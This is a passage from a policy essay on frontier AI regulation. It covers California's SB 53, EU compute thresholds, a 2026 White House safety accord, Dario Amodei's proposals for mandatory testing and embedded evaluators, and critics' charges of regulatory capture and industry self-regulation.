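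SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outsiders were involved in it. Catastrophic risks include expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size. The law does not specify which tests a developer must run or what score should stop a release.

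OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the California law and the EU code. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes testing summaries, safety frameworks and system cards as already required by California and New York law, although New York's requirements do not apply yet.

The short deadlines in these laws mostly start with an incident, such as a death or the theft of a model. A test result showing that a model could help make a weapon does not necessarily count as an incident. California's government might first learn of that result from the public report at release, or from the summaries of internal-use risks that large developers send to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. Requiring companies to report within days that a model has crossed a threshold would be more useful for early detection than a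 shorter deadline after harm has occurred.

Both sets of rules also depend on training compute, which is a weak signal of capability. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On a plain reading, that excludes most of the Claude models released in 2026, though Anthropic still publishes system cards for its models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, both capable open-weight models, are below that threshold. The Commission can designate such models on other grounds, but it would have to identify them first.

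No US federal law imposes a comparable duty to test models or report their capabilities. The closest equivalent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. The signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

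### Proposals to make testing mandatory

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants some of these practices to become law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on five principles:

- developers must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators work inside the companies
- speed limits prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
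- governments and companies control the pace at which the most advanced models develop

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers both infeasible and undesirable.

Embedded evaluators would probably help early detection in biology the most. Amodei's earlier essay, from September, called for giving them access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. An evaluator inside the company could see warning signs during training, before the model is nearly finished, and would have more time than the 22 days SecureBio had. But someone who works beside a company's staff every day may find it harder to criticise them, so evaluators who publish unwelcome findings need protection.

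The plan also includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. That would be long enough for a well-prepared desk trial and possibly for the laboratory sessions of a trial like Active Site's, but not for the full 237 days. The wait applies to AI development inside the company, not to public release, so lawmakers would need a separate rule to give biologists the same time before a launch.

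David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they regulate, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Large developers, including Amodei's company, can afford audits and permanent evaluators more easily than start-ups can, so strict requirements might protect them from competition.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a different objection to the September essay. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was proposing how fast everyone should go. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk had both responded favourably, which could reflect a shared concern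 about safety or a shared interest in keeping rivals out.

Amodei argues that careful companies can raise standards in the rest of the industry, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This may be true, but he is describing his own company's record.

The two objections lead to different remedies. If capture means that any costly rule favours large companies, the obvious remedy is fewer rules or an exemption for small developers. SB 53 already partly exempts them by reserving its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In biology, though, such an exemption has a serious drawback, because a small company can publish an open-weight model as dangerous as a large company's. If the problem is self-regulation, the remedy is a stronger and more independent regulator.

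Both objections are good reasons to look closely at who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can publish without the company's permission, but neither shows that mandatory testing would fail to detect dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's own policy proposal, each leading developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. This duty will provide much less protection if the developer can choose the evaluator and replace it after a critical report than if a public body appoints the evaluator.

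Anthropic also wants federal law to override state law, but only on the safety functions the federal law covers. If Congress adopted weaker duties than California's on those functions, developers might have to report less than they do now.
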